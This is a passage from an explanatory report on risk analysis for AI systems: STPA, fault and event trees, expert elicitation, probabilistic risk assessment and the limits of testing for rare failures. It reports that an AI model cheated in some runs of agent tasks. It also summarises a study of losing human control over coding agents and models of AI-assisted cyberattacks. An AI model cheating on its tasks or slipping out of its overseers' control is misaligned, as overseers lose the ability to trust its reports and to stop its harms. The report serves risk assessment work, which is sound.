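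Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites a Google pilot study as evidence that STPA needn't be expensive. Two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months. Google judged that doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

If the figure is right, the pilot was well worth its cost. But the figure is an estimate of what would have happened without the pilot, and John Thomas, one of the two people who reported it, also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Mylius doesn't mention a comparison in which two other engineers spent the same five months using another method, so the pilot is better evidence that STPA finds real defects than that it finds more of them than other methods do.

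Google's later USENIX article makes larger claims. It reports that Google's engineers found hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage, and that each analysis took some "engineer-weeks". It also claims that most accidents in complex systems happen when every part works as designed, but it gives no count to support this.

An STPA analysis can also be small. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis of a programme that selects training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, for a total of about 50 hours of work. The presenters called the result accurate but "not exhaustive".

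Learning the method may take the most effort. Holthaus reports that participants in a two-day course on control structures found it hard to choose the right level of detail for their diagrams. Only about half of those registered for Google's first three-day workshop on the whole method turned up. Most people who attended said they enjoyed it but didn't try STPA on their own systems afterwards. An emergency service that sends one analyst on a course shouldn't expect a usable analysis within a week.

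### Applications to AI

Rismani and colleagues did three case studies to see whether STPA needs changes for AI. One system, in the Netherlands, warns doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Another, in Canada, adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human in the loop. The third case study covered image generators that artists use to plan videos. The analyses drew on very different amounts of information. For the sepsis system, the lead author held one preliminary meeting with the developers and relied mainly on a published paper. For the insulin system, she met two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

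They concluded that the main steps of STPA apply to AI but need some adaptation, because AI systems differ in how opaque they are, how independently they act and how varied their outputs are. They also listed benefits, such as finding hazards that build up from several small problems and tracing each harm to someone who could reduce it. This was the analysts' own assessment of their experience, and a comparison with an FMEA of the same systems would have made the benefits more convincing.

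Mylius applied STPA to the most advanced general-purpose models. He worked from a published outline of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, not from a real company's system. He listed 18 hazards, concentrated on one, and traced four unsafe control actions to their causes. Some causes were technical, but others were organisational, such as security staff who lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research managers resist.

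Mylius judged that covering these causes would strengthen the safety case. That seems right, but it wasn't a hard test of the method, because the outline was never meant to be exhaustive. He also says that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He is mainly comparing his method with the expert workshops and internal discussions that AI companies describe in their safety frameworks. Unlike those, a structured search lets an outsider check what it covered.

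*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed of the three studies. It examines AI agents that write code inside the company that developed them. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. The study models a generic company based on public documents, and its analysis covers six losses, eight hazards and a control structure with three controllers: a safety team, a software engineer and the agent.

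The analysis derived 22 unsafe control actions from seven control actions, and a language model used these to draft about 250 loss scenarios. The scenarios were too detailed to use, so a second copy of the model grouped them into 35 general types. In one type, information that was once accurate has gone out of date, as with the man and his hip. In another, the safety team correctly decides to stop an agent, but the approval procedure delays the decision until it is too late.

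Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. With the first, *Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis*, they searched published safety frameworks for missing controls. They found, for example, that the documents mention a power to pause or restrict a model without naming who holds it, though the companies may well have settled this internally. The second, the *Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, is used to find problems caused by ordinary variation in everyday work. A company might upgrade its model overnight while its monitoring is still adjusted to the old one. Or staff might grant a few more exceptions each month, each for a good reason, until the limits have little effect.

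Carlucci and colleagues argue that tests of the model alone would not have revealed these problems. This is convincing, because most of the problems concern people and procedures. It is less clear that the problems exist. They say they haven't confirmed any of them in practice, and that other analysts might draw a different diagram and find different hazards. They also didn't estimate likelihoods or rank their findings, because the data they would need isn't public.

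STPA itself does not estimate likelihoods, so its list of scenarios may include both a weekly nuisance and something that will never happen. The emergency service has to separate these in another step. It is better placed to do so than an outside researcher, since its records would show how many people call back and how many of them report something worse.

The dependence on the diagram is harder to deal with. If the analyst draws the caller as someone who calls once, the man with the injured hip will not appear in the analysis, however carefully the team works through the four forms. Lists of failure modes also depend on who draws them up, as the six medical physicists found. It would make sense for two analysts to draw the control structure separately and discuss the differences before either spends a month on scenarios.

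### Does STPA find more than other methods?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods did and many more, and took much less time and money. They support this with a footnote citing presentations at MIT's own workshops on STPA, where unfavorable comparisons are unlikely to be presented.

Some of the systems analysed had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about. According to Leveson and Thomas, only STPA found the cause in some of these cases. This is a much better test than an ordinary case study because the analysts can't rely on hindsight, but the handbook doesn't give the number of such cases or the number of times STPA missed the cause.

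The AI studies don't settle whether STPA finds these hazards better than FMEA or HAZOP. Carlucci and colleagues set FMEA and HAZOP aside because of how those methods work, without trying them on the same system. A proper comparison would give two equally experienced teams the same system and the same number of hours, then check both lists of hazards against the incidents of the next few years. Until someone does this, the case for STPA rests mainly on its logic, which is good. A team that has to ask what happens when a priority stays in force too long is more likely to think of a patient who gets worse.

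### Choosing a method

Part-by-part analysis works better when the parts have clear specifications and one failure can directly cause harm, as with the link that drops a caller's location. STPA could also find that failure, under H-2, but FMEA finds it faster and produces a row that the phone technician can act on.

STPA is more useful when people and software base decisions on information from each other. It also has an advantage early in a project, because analysts can draw a control structure before a parts list exists. If the emergency service had drawn one before it bought the queue software, it could have asked the supplier to make repeat calls trigger a new ranking. Now that it has bought the software, it may have to pay the supplier for that change.

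The emergency service should use both STPA and FMEA, probably starting with STPA. Its control structure shows which links and decisions matter, and the team can then use FMEA to examine how each of them might break. The team can also use each method to check remedies found with the other. For example, ranking a record again when new text arrives solves the problem of the man with the injured hip, but the re-ranking is a new function that might not start, so it needs its own row in the FMEA table.

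A team with little time can limit the work to one serious hazard. Mylius notes that the team still needs a detailed control structure but saves time in the third stage, when analysts look only for unsafe control actions that lead to the loss they care about most. For the emergency service, the team would keep H-1 and leave the leaked addresses for later.

Neither method explains what happens inside the ranking model. STPA represents the model as one box in the diagram. This is enough to show that the model never receives the second call, but not to estimate how often it would misjudge that call if it received it.

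## Estimating how often a scenario happens and how bad it is

FMEA and STPA produce long lists of things that could go wrong. Someone who can afford only a few new safeguards also needs to know how often each scenario happens and how much harm it does. Nobody has good statistics on very rare accidents, so engineers break them into more common events whose frequency they can look up or at least guess.

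### Fault trees

A *fault tree* starts from the event assessors want to avoid and works backwards to its causes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a top-down method. Causes join at OR gates, where any one of them is enough to produce the event above, or at AND gates, where all of them have to happen.

Here is a small fault tree for the emergency service, with invented figures:

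- A life-threatening call gets a late ambulance because of its rank (AND)
  - The model ranks the call too low (OR)
    - The text has lost the key words: 0.8% of life-threatening calls
    - The model gives too little weight to the symptoms: 1.2%
  - The second check misses the error: 5%
  - The dispatcher doesn't correct it: 20%

If the causes are independent, the probabilities below an AND gate multiply. For an OR gate with two independent causes, the rule is

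P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B).

The subtraction avoids counting a call twice when both things go wrong with it. It hardly matters here, because the result is 1.99% and adding the two figures gives 2%. It matters a lot for likely causes. If two causes have a probability of 60% each, the formula gives 84%, while adding them would give an impossible 120%.

The AND gate then gives 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or two in every 10,000 life-threatening calls. The tree also shows that perfect speech-to-text software would prevent only about 40% of the wrong ranks.

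### Event trees

An *event tree* works in the opposite direction, starting from a first event and branching at each safeguard depending on whether it works. In the invented service, the first event is that the model ranks a life-threatening call too low, which happens 40 times a year.

| What happens next | Calculation | Calls a year |
|---|---|---|
| The second check catches the error | 40 × 0.95 | 38 |
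| The second check misses it, and the dispatcher corrects it | 40 × 0.05 × 0.8 | 1.6 |
| The second check misses it, and the dispatcher doesn't correct it | 40 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 0.4 |

The last row is 2,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.4 delayed responses a year, or two every five years. About two years in three would have none.

The 0.2 must be the share of errors the dispatcher fails to correct after the second check has already missed them. Using his miss rate for all wrong ranks assumes that he and the check fail independently. If the same muddled text causes both to fail, the true figure is higher than 0.4.

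The calculation also treats every uncorrected rank as a delay, though a low rank causes little delay when five ambulances are idle. And it covers only one kind of scenario. The man with the injured hip isn't in this tree, because the model ranked his call correctly. His case needs a separate tree that starts with "a waiting patient gets worse", and the service's total is the sum over all its trees.

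Each branch needs a consequence as well as a frequency. If one in ten of these delays led to a death (another invented figure), the service would expect 0.04 deaths a year from this cause, or one every 25 years. The one-in-ten figure is probably harder to estimate than the 5% or the 20%, because it depends on the length of the delay and the patient's condition.

### Bow-ties

A *bow-tie* diagram joins the two trees. The dangerous state, such as "a life-threatening call has too low a rank", goes in the middle, with the fault tree of its causes on the left and the event tree of its outcomes on the right. Assessors then draw each safeguard across the line it interrupts. Safeguards that prevent wrong ranks, such as replaying old calls before a software update, go on the left. The second check and the dispatcher go on the right, because they act only once a rank is wrong.

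Bow-tie diagrams often have no numbers. They are mainly useful for showing the analysis to people who won't read a fault tree. The head of the control room could see at once that the line from "the patient gets worse while waiting" has no safeguard.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Nobody at the service could know that the second check misses exactly 5% of errors. Suppose the staff will say only that the model ranks 1% to 4% of life-threatening calls too low, that the second check misses 2% to 10% of those errors, and that the dispatcher fails to correct 10% to 30% of the remaining ones. The lowest values give 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.04 delayed responses a year, or one every 25 years. The highest give 2,000 × 0.04 × 0.10 × 0.3 = 2.4 a year, or one every five months. These estimates differ by a factor of 60, although no single range spans more than a factor of five.

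Both extremes are unlikely, because all three values would have to be at the same end of their ranges. A *Monte Carlo simulation* shows how unlikely they are by picking a random value from each range, multiplying the values, recording the result and repeating this thousands of times.

Someone first has to decide how likely each value within a range is. One common choice is the PERT distribution, which needs a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*, and has an average of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. If the service uses the original figures as the most likely values, the simulated answers average 0.46. About nine in ten lie between 0.2 and 0.85, and only one or two in a hundred are above 1. But if it treats all values within each range as equally likely, the average rises to 0.6. Even 10,000 runs of the simulation can't show which of these assumptions is right.

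A *Bayesian network* is useful when one condition affects several numbers. It is a diagram of boxes and arrows in which each box holds probabilities that depend on the boxes pointing to it. Suppose that a quarter of life-threatening calls arrive in busy hours, when the dispatcher fails to correct 50% of the errors that reach him, compared with 10% in quiet hours. His average is still 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. But if a manager enters "storm tonight" into the network, the figure rises to 50%, and she might call in a second dispatcher. She can also reason backwards from an error the dispatcher missed. Busy hours account for 0.125 of the 0.2, so the chance that it happened in a busy hour is 62.5%.

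### Asking experts for numbers

The best source for these figures is the service's own records. Where records don't exist, assessors have to ask people, and the usual careful method is *structured expert elicitation*.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used a procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers for every quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. They also write down their reasons. The experts then meet to discuss their differences. Afterwards, each gives a second set of estimates in private, which makes it easier to disagree with the most senior person in the room.

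Experts find it hard to judge how confident they should be. Assessors can test this with *calibration questions*, to which the assessors know the answers and the experts don't. For example, they might ask dispatchers what share of last year's calls from care homes turned out to be life-threatening. If an expert gives 90% ranges, about nine in ten should contain the true answer. If only four in ten do, the expert is overconfident, and the assessors can give their estimates less weight. The test takes a fair number of questions, and they need to resemble the real subject, because a dispatcher who knows a lot about care homes may still be a poor judge of new software.

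The simpler option is to weight all the experts equally. Murray, Quarks and their co-authors did this by having each simulation run draw all its values from one randomly chosen expert. They also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their guesses were far from the group's average, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' judgment. Correlations for individual experts ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. These correlations don't measure accuracy, because the whole group might be wrong. One expert, apparently without noticing, gave a figure three times lower than the baseline the estimate was supposed to start from.

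Assessors should report disagreements as well as averages. If one supervisor thinks dispatchers fail to correct 10% of errors and another thinks 30%, the average of 20% matches neither estimate. The first supervisor may have been thinking of a quiet shift and the second of a storm. In that case they agree, and the analysis needs a separate figure for each condition.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

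Engineers call the whole procedure, from scenarios to probabilities and consequences, *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA). It became prominent in the Apollo programme and later spread to nuclear power and chemical plants. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for general-purpose models.

They explain that the ordinary version fits badly because it combines the failure rates of known parts, which a neural network doesn't have, and because an advanced AI system might fail in ways nobody put in the diagram. They compare such a system to "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". This comparison fits a capable agent better than the model in the emergency service, which doesn't change between updates and whose errors the staff can count.

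In this method, assessors start from the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and trace how these could lead to harm in society. They then break each scenario into pieces, compare the pieces with reference examples and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook combines the results in a report card.

The estimates are bands that each cover about a factor of ten, because the data don't support anything finer. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues give the suggested formula for likelihood:

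P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Suppose the scenario is that someone uses a new model to flood an emergency number with convincing fake calls, so that real callers can't get through. The assessors might put the three probabilities for the coming year at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 (invented figures). Multiplying them gives 0.005, which is in the band between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If the true chance of misuse were half as large, the result would stay in the same band, which is a good reason to use bands. The drawback is that a safeguard that halved the risk wouldn't change the band either.

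Murray and colleagues call the approach systematic but say it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Their own method covers fewer scenarios and estimates each step separately.

### Nine models of cyber attack

SaferAI, the non-profit behind both Murray papers, has applied its method to AI-assisted cyberattacks by criminals and states. Touzet and colleagues describe an existing cybersecurity method, FAIR, which uses Monte Carlo simulation to express a company's risk as an expected loss in dollars. They also report that data are scarce, since many victims keep quiet about break-ins and attackers don't publish their attempts.

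Murray and colleagues built nine scenarios, from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to states that steal secrets. In each, the expected yearly loss is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt.

In an invented example, a hundred gangs make ten attempts each a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by half, no single change looks dramatic, but the total rises about fivefold, to about $51 million.

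The researchers estimate an attack's chance of success by splitting it into steps from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use, such as getting in, moving through the network and avoiding detection. They give each step a probability of success, assuming the previous step succeeded, and the attack works only if every step does. This leaves out partial successes, such as stealing half the files.

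To estimate a baseline without useful AI, the researchers used figures from security companies, police, government agencies and the press, and an expert reviewed each scenario. They then needed to know how the four factors would change with AI at different levels of skill. They measured skill by the hardest task an AI system could complete on two tests: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities.

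Nine of the 43 human experts the researchers approached estimated the changes for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Each had to supply 50 sets of numbers, one for each combination of ten factors and five levels of difficulty. That was too slow to repeat eight times, so for the full set of scenarios the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different imaginary experts. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

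In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was higher still with an imagined AI that could complete every task in both tests. The biggest contributor among the four factors varied, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. Uncertainty generally grew with the AI's skill.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected loss fell. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. The language model's output often included the argument that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. This second effect is an artefact of the method, so the fall is weak evidence that AI makes spies less effective.

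The scenario that both groups estimated is a useful check on the language model. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates are multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human experts' figures as with the language model's. The humans may have overestimated the risk, but the language model's results for the other eight scenarios may well be too low. The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

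### Why a capability score is not a risk estimate

The same gap shows why a test score can't replace an estimate of risk. Both groups of estimators received the same information about what the AI could do, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten because they disagreed about what attackers would do with that skill.

The scores also measure only some of the relevant skills. Neither test covers deceiving people, yet the largest estimated increase with the AI of October 2025 was in the scenario about fraudulent emails. That estimate assumes that skill at hacking exercises is a rough guide to skill at deception.

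Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers can use everything the AI can do, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they run a modified open model. An AI with a higher score might also help defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers do.

The emergency service is a simpler example. Its model misses 2% of life-threatening calls, and with a second check the service has 0.4 delayed responses a year. A neighbouring service with the same number of calls and the same model but no second check would have 2,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 8 a year. Its risk would be 20 times as high, even though the model's test results would be identical at both services.

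### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is one of the few cases where such estimates can be checked against what happened. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which the physicist Richard Feynman wrote for the commission investigating the 1986 loss of *Challenger*, reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

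NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions before the programme ended and lost two Shuttles, an average of one loss every 67.5 flights. The chance of at least two losses would have been about 39% if the engineers' estimate had been right, and about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right.

The managers had past experience to draw on, since 121 of nearly 2,900 rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful work might get the failure rate for such rockets below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the Shuttle carried people, so "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. An AI supplier could easily make the same mistake by entering its target for missed calls in the column for estimates.

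The engineers were also too optimistic, at least about the early flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's later risk model and 30 years of experience to calculate what the risk had been at different stages. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that the result for the first flight was 1 in 12. Earlier predictions were 1 in 35 from one early analysis, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 from another, and 1 in 131 from a PRA of limited scope.

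The calculation benefited from hindsight, since the later model included what NASA had learned from both accidents. But it also shows why two accidents in 135 flights don't prove that 1 in 100 was about right. Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights but eventually dropped almost tenfold, so the overall average combines a very dangerous early Shuttle with a much safer late one. An AI model that gets a new version every few months has the same problem, because its average risk over a year may not match the risk of any one version.

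### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Another way to test a method is to have several teams apply it to the same case. Between 1998 and 2001, a European project called ASSURANCE did this with a plant that stored ammonia, a toxic gas. Seven teams from companies, universities and public institutes received the same documents, visited the site and asked questions. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) reported the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*.

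Six of the teams calculated frequencies, and their estimates differed by up to four orders of magnitude. For the rupture of one ten-inch pipe, the highest estimate was 20,000 times the lowest.

Much of the difference between the estimates came from the teams' assumptions. Some teams analysed 10 metres of the pipe and others up to 900. Some assumed it was always in use, while one counted only 20 hours a year. When all the teams recalculated for 10 metres and 8,000 hours, the highest estimate was only about six times the lowest. Other differences, such as the choice of published failure rate, were harder to remove. Teams sometimes took different numbers from the same source.

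The recalculation barely narrowed the widest disagreement, which was over the arm that connects ammonia trucks to the plant. The highest estimate for its failure was still 14,000 times the lowest. One team had split the failure into four causes but could find data for only one. It guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. A fault tree works by breaking an event into smaller pieces, which helps only if somebody knows more about the pieces than about the whole.

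The teams disagreed about consequences too. For a ruptured tank on a ship, their estimates of the distance within which the gas could kill ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. One reason was that nobody knew how much ammonia would evaporate from water, and the teams' assumptions ranged from 8% to 60%. The teams also interpreted "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank differently. Some imagined that the whole tank vanished in an instant, others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold, and one assumed that only part of the roof would break. Staff at the emergency service might disagree in the same way about what counts as a "delayed response".

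Lauridsen and colleagues also mention an earlier exercise in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. A single team's reported range is therefore likely to be too narrow, presumably including the range of 0.04 to 2.4.

### False precision and what the numbers are good for

Critics of quantitative risk assessment accuse it of false precision. An estimate of 0.4 looks like a measurement, and a manager may remember it and forget the range. If competent teams' estimates can differ by a factor of 10,000, someone could probably find a team whose estimate shows that almost any plant meets almost any limit.

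George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer, has defended making these estimates because they help analysts rank scenarios and expose assumptions. On this view, both uses matter more than the absolute figures.

ASSURANCE gives some support to the claim about ranking. Lauridsen and colleagues found that the six teams nearly agreed on which accidents were most likely and fully agreed that a truck tank rupture was the least likely. But the agreement was fragile, because when the teams recalculated with common assumptions, one team's figure for the truck tank rose more than 600-fold, from last to fourth on its list of 11.

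The seventh team used no probabilities and counted how many independent things had to go wrong for each accident to happen. It ranked the truck tank among the most likely accidents and a failure at the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, though most of the other teams ranked the unloading arm near the top. Counting safeguards without asking how good they are can apparently reverse a ranking. This matters for AI systems because their developers often list several layers of protection without saying how often each one fails.

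The claim about assumptions has better support. The difference between 10 and 900 metres of pipe was noticed because the teams had to calculate something. If they had only written "unlikely", they could have agreed on the word while assuming different lengths of pipe. Lauridsen and colleagues found that "likely event" meant different things to different teams.

Comparisons within one calculation are also more reliable than the total. In the emergency service's formula, halving the second check's miss rate halves the number of delayed responses whatever the other values are, whether the total is 0.04 or 2.4 a year. This assumes that the change doesn't affect the dispatcher. The service can therefore compare two remedies without knowing the true total, but the comparison can't show that the total is low enough.

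The ranges also show where better data would help most. The second check's miss rate spans a factor of five, compared with four for the model's and three for the dispatcher's, so the service should probably measure the second check first, for example by giving it old calls with deliberately wrong ranks. When the service reports the result, it should give the range next to the 0.4, cite the source of each number and say which ones are guesses.

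## What testing can show about rare failures

The emergency service could measure its second check in an afternoon by running it on 60 old life-threatening calls that staff have deliberately ranked too low. If the check misses 5% of such calls, it should miss about three of the 60. If it misses 12, the estimate of delayed responses should rise from 0.4 a year to about 1.6.

Testing is much less useful when failures are rare. In an invented example, a supplier claims that its new ranking model ranks fewer than 1 in 10,000 life-threatening calls too low, compared with 1 in 50 for the present model. Testing the new model on 60 such calls would reveal almost nothing about this claim, because a model with ten times the claimed failure rate would still get all 60 right 94% of the time.

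### The rule of three

If a model fails on a share *p* of calls, and the calls are independent, the probability of *n* calls without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

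p ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a failure. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the service must handle 30,000 life-threatening calls without a failure. It gets 2,000 a year, so this would take 15 years.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a run of this length without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the model has a 95% chance of meeting the target, because that chance also depends on how plausible the supplier's claim was before the test.

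A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n* and increases the 15 years to nearly 24. This tempts testers to dismiss the failure as a special case, for example because the caller was drunk.

The test is also hard for good models to pass. If the new model's true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the target, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 calls without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 285,000.

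### Software that must almost never fail

In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that testing could not establish the very low failure rates required of critical aircraft software. A common target for a system whose failure could bring down an airliner is less than one such failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the software. Ten thousand copies running side by side would still need 34 years.

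Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by calculating how well a failure-free record predicts future reliability. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. If the software has then run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). Ten years without failure therefore give an even chance of ten more, but only a 1 in 11 chance of a hundred more. An assessor who tests for a thousand hours and wants to claim a million must rely mostly on what they believed before the test.

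The emergency service's target is far less extreme, and its main problem is having too few calls. Fifteen services of the same size could together collect 30,000 life-threatening calls in one year if they all used the same model.

### What Waymo's mileage can show

In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they do no worse than the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

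Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published data covering 127 million miles driven without a human driver through September 2025. It reported 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same cities.

Waymo's 127 million miles are enough to learn something about injuries. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, ordinary driving would produce about 98 injuries over that distance. A large reduction from a number that size is very unlikely to be luck, though Waymo calculates the human benchmark itself, which could account for some of the difference.

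The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Ordinary driving over the same distance would cause only 1.4 deaths on average, with a 25% chance of none. Even over 300 million miles, it would cause about three deaths on average, with a 16% chance of one or none.

In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another vehicle died. The Waymo seems to have had no part in causing the crash, but the American average includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one in Waymo's count. That one death raises the required mileage from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

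### What the rule takes for granted

The rule of three assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the system will meet in use. If the fifteen services are all in cities, their 30,000 calls are weak evidence of how the model will perform for a service whose callers are mostly farmers. Even when the bound on the average failure rate is low, the model may serve one group badly. Callers with the mis-transcribed accent make 1% of the calls, so a run of 30,000 life-threatening calls includes about 300 of theirs. Even if the model got all 300 right, the upper bound on its failure rate for this group would be 1 in 100.

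The trials must be independent too. A supplier without 30,000 real calls might take 300 and have a language model write a hundred versions of each. If the versions of a call tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 300 trials than to 30,000, and the bound is again about 1 in 100. Similarly, 30,000 messages from five-message conversations amount to at most 6,000 trials.

The bound also holds only if someone notices every failure, which is doubtful while crews have no way to report how ill each patient was. If half the failures go unnoticed, the bound after 30,000 apparently failure-free calls is 2 in 10,000 instead of 1.

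Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discussed several problems of this kind in a research paper published on 13 November 2026. The paper criticises safety tests that count only refusals, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. A model that refuses every question about suicide could get a perfect score on such a test without helping a person in danger.

Anthropic also criticises single-question tests. In one of its examples, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless on its own. Anthropic therefore recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model would fail if it gave an inappropriate answer at any point in the conversation.

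Test scores can also be misleading. An AI grader may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning, and a model may recognise test questions from its training data. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, adds that scores can change with the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. She quotes Anthropic's conclusion that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Even a test with millions of questions can have these problems, because a larger sample makes the measurement more precise but doesn't change what the test measures.

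### A new version restarts the count

The rule also assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test. If the emergency service's supplier releases four versions a year, each version handles about 500 life-threatening calls. Even if a version gets every call right, the bound on its failure rate is only 3/500, or about 1 in 170, and the count restarts with the next version. The service could run for 15 years without showing that the version in use meets the target. Waymo's mileage also spans several versions of its software, so its overall record, like the Shuttle's, may not describe the current version.

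Replaying old calls is faster. With an archive of 30,000 life-threatening calls, the service could test each new version in a day. But the supplier must not have trained the model on those calls. It also must not fix the failures one by one and then claim a clean run on the same archive, which would show only that the model can now handle those calls. And if the service has to build the archive from its own calls alone, the oldest will be 15 years old.

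Some outside testers repeat their work for each release. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes new models' results on a set of benchmarks whose questions the company keeps private. In November 2026 it added two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Hydrogen and Neon, six days apart. Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs on ordinary agent tasks, more than twice Neon's rate of 8.0%. The two models may differ in size or purpose, but the results show that one model's failure rate can't be assumed to hold for others in the same family.

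In a December 2026 post, *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI accepts that evidence that was good enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next. An assessor therefore has to decide how much of the old evidence she can keep. Suppose she is 95% confident that the old version meets the target and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. If those judgments are independent, she can be about 86% confident in the new version before she tests it. The 90% is harder to justify, because an update can introduce new errors, such as giving falls too low a ranking.

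### Using what is already known

Bayesian statistics offers a formal way to combine earlier evidence with the results of a test with no failures. The assessor states how likely she thinks each failure rate is, and the test results shift these probabilities. But two assessors with different starting opinions can draw different conclusions from the same test, and few people have a detailed opinion about every possible failure rate.

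*Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Peter Bishop and colleagues set out in 2011, asks for much less. The assessor might say only that she is θ confident that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value ε. The method then looks for the starting opinion that fits this statement and gives the least favourable answer. It places all her confidence in a good system at exactly ε, and all her doubt just above the target p₀, where a bad system would be most likely to pass the test. After *n* clean trials, her confidence that the system meets the target is at least

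θe^(−nε) / [θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−np₀)].

For the emergency service, let p₀ be 1 in 10,000 and ε be 1 in 100,000. The number of clean calls needed for 95% confidence then depends heavily on θ:

| Confidence beforehand that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean calls needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 | 16 |
| 80% | 17,300 | 9 |
| 90% | 8,300 | 4 |

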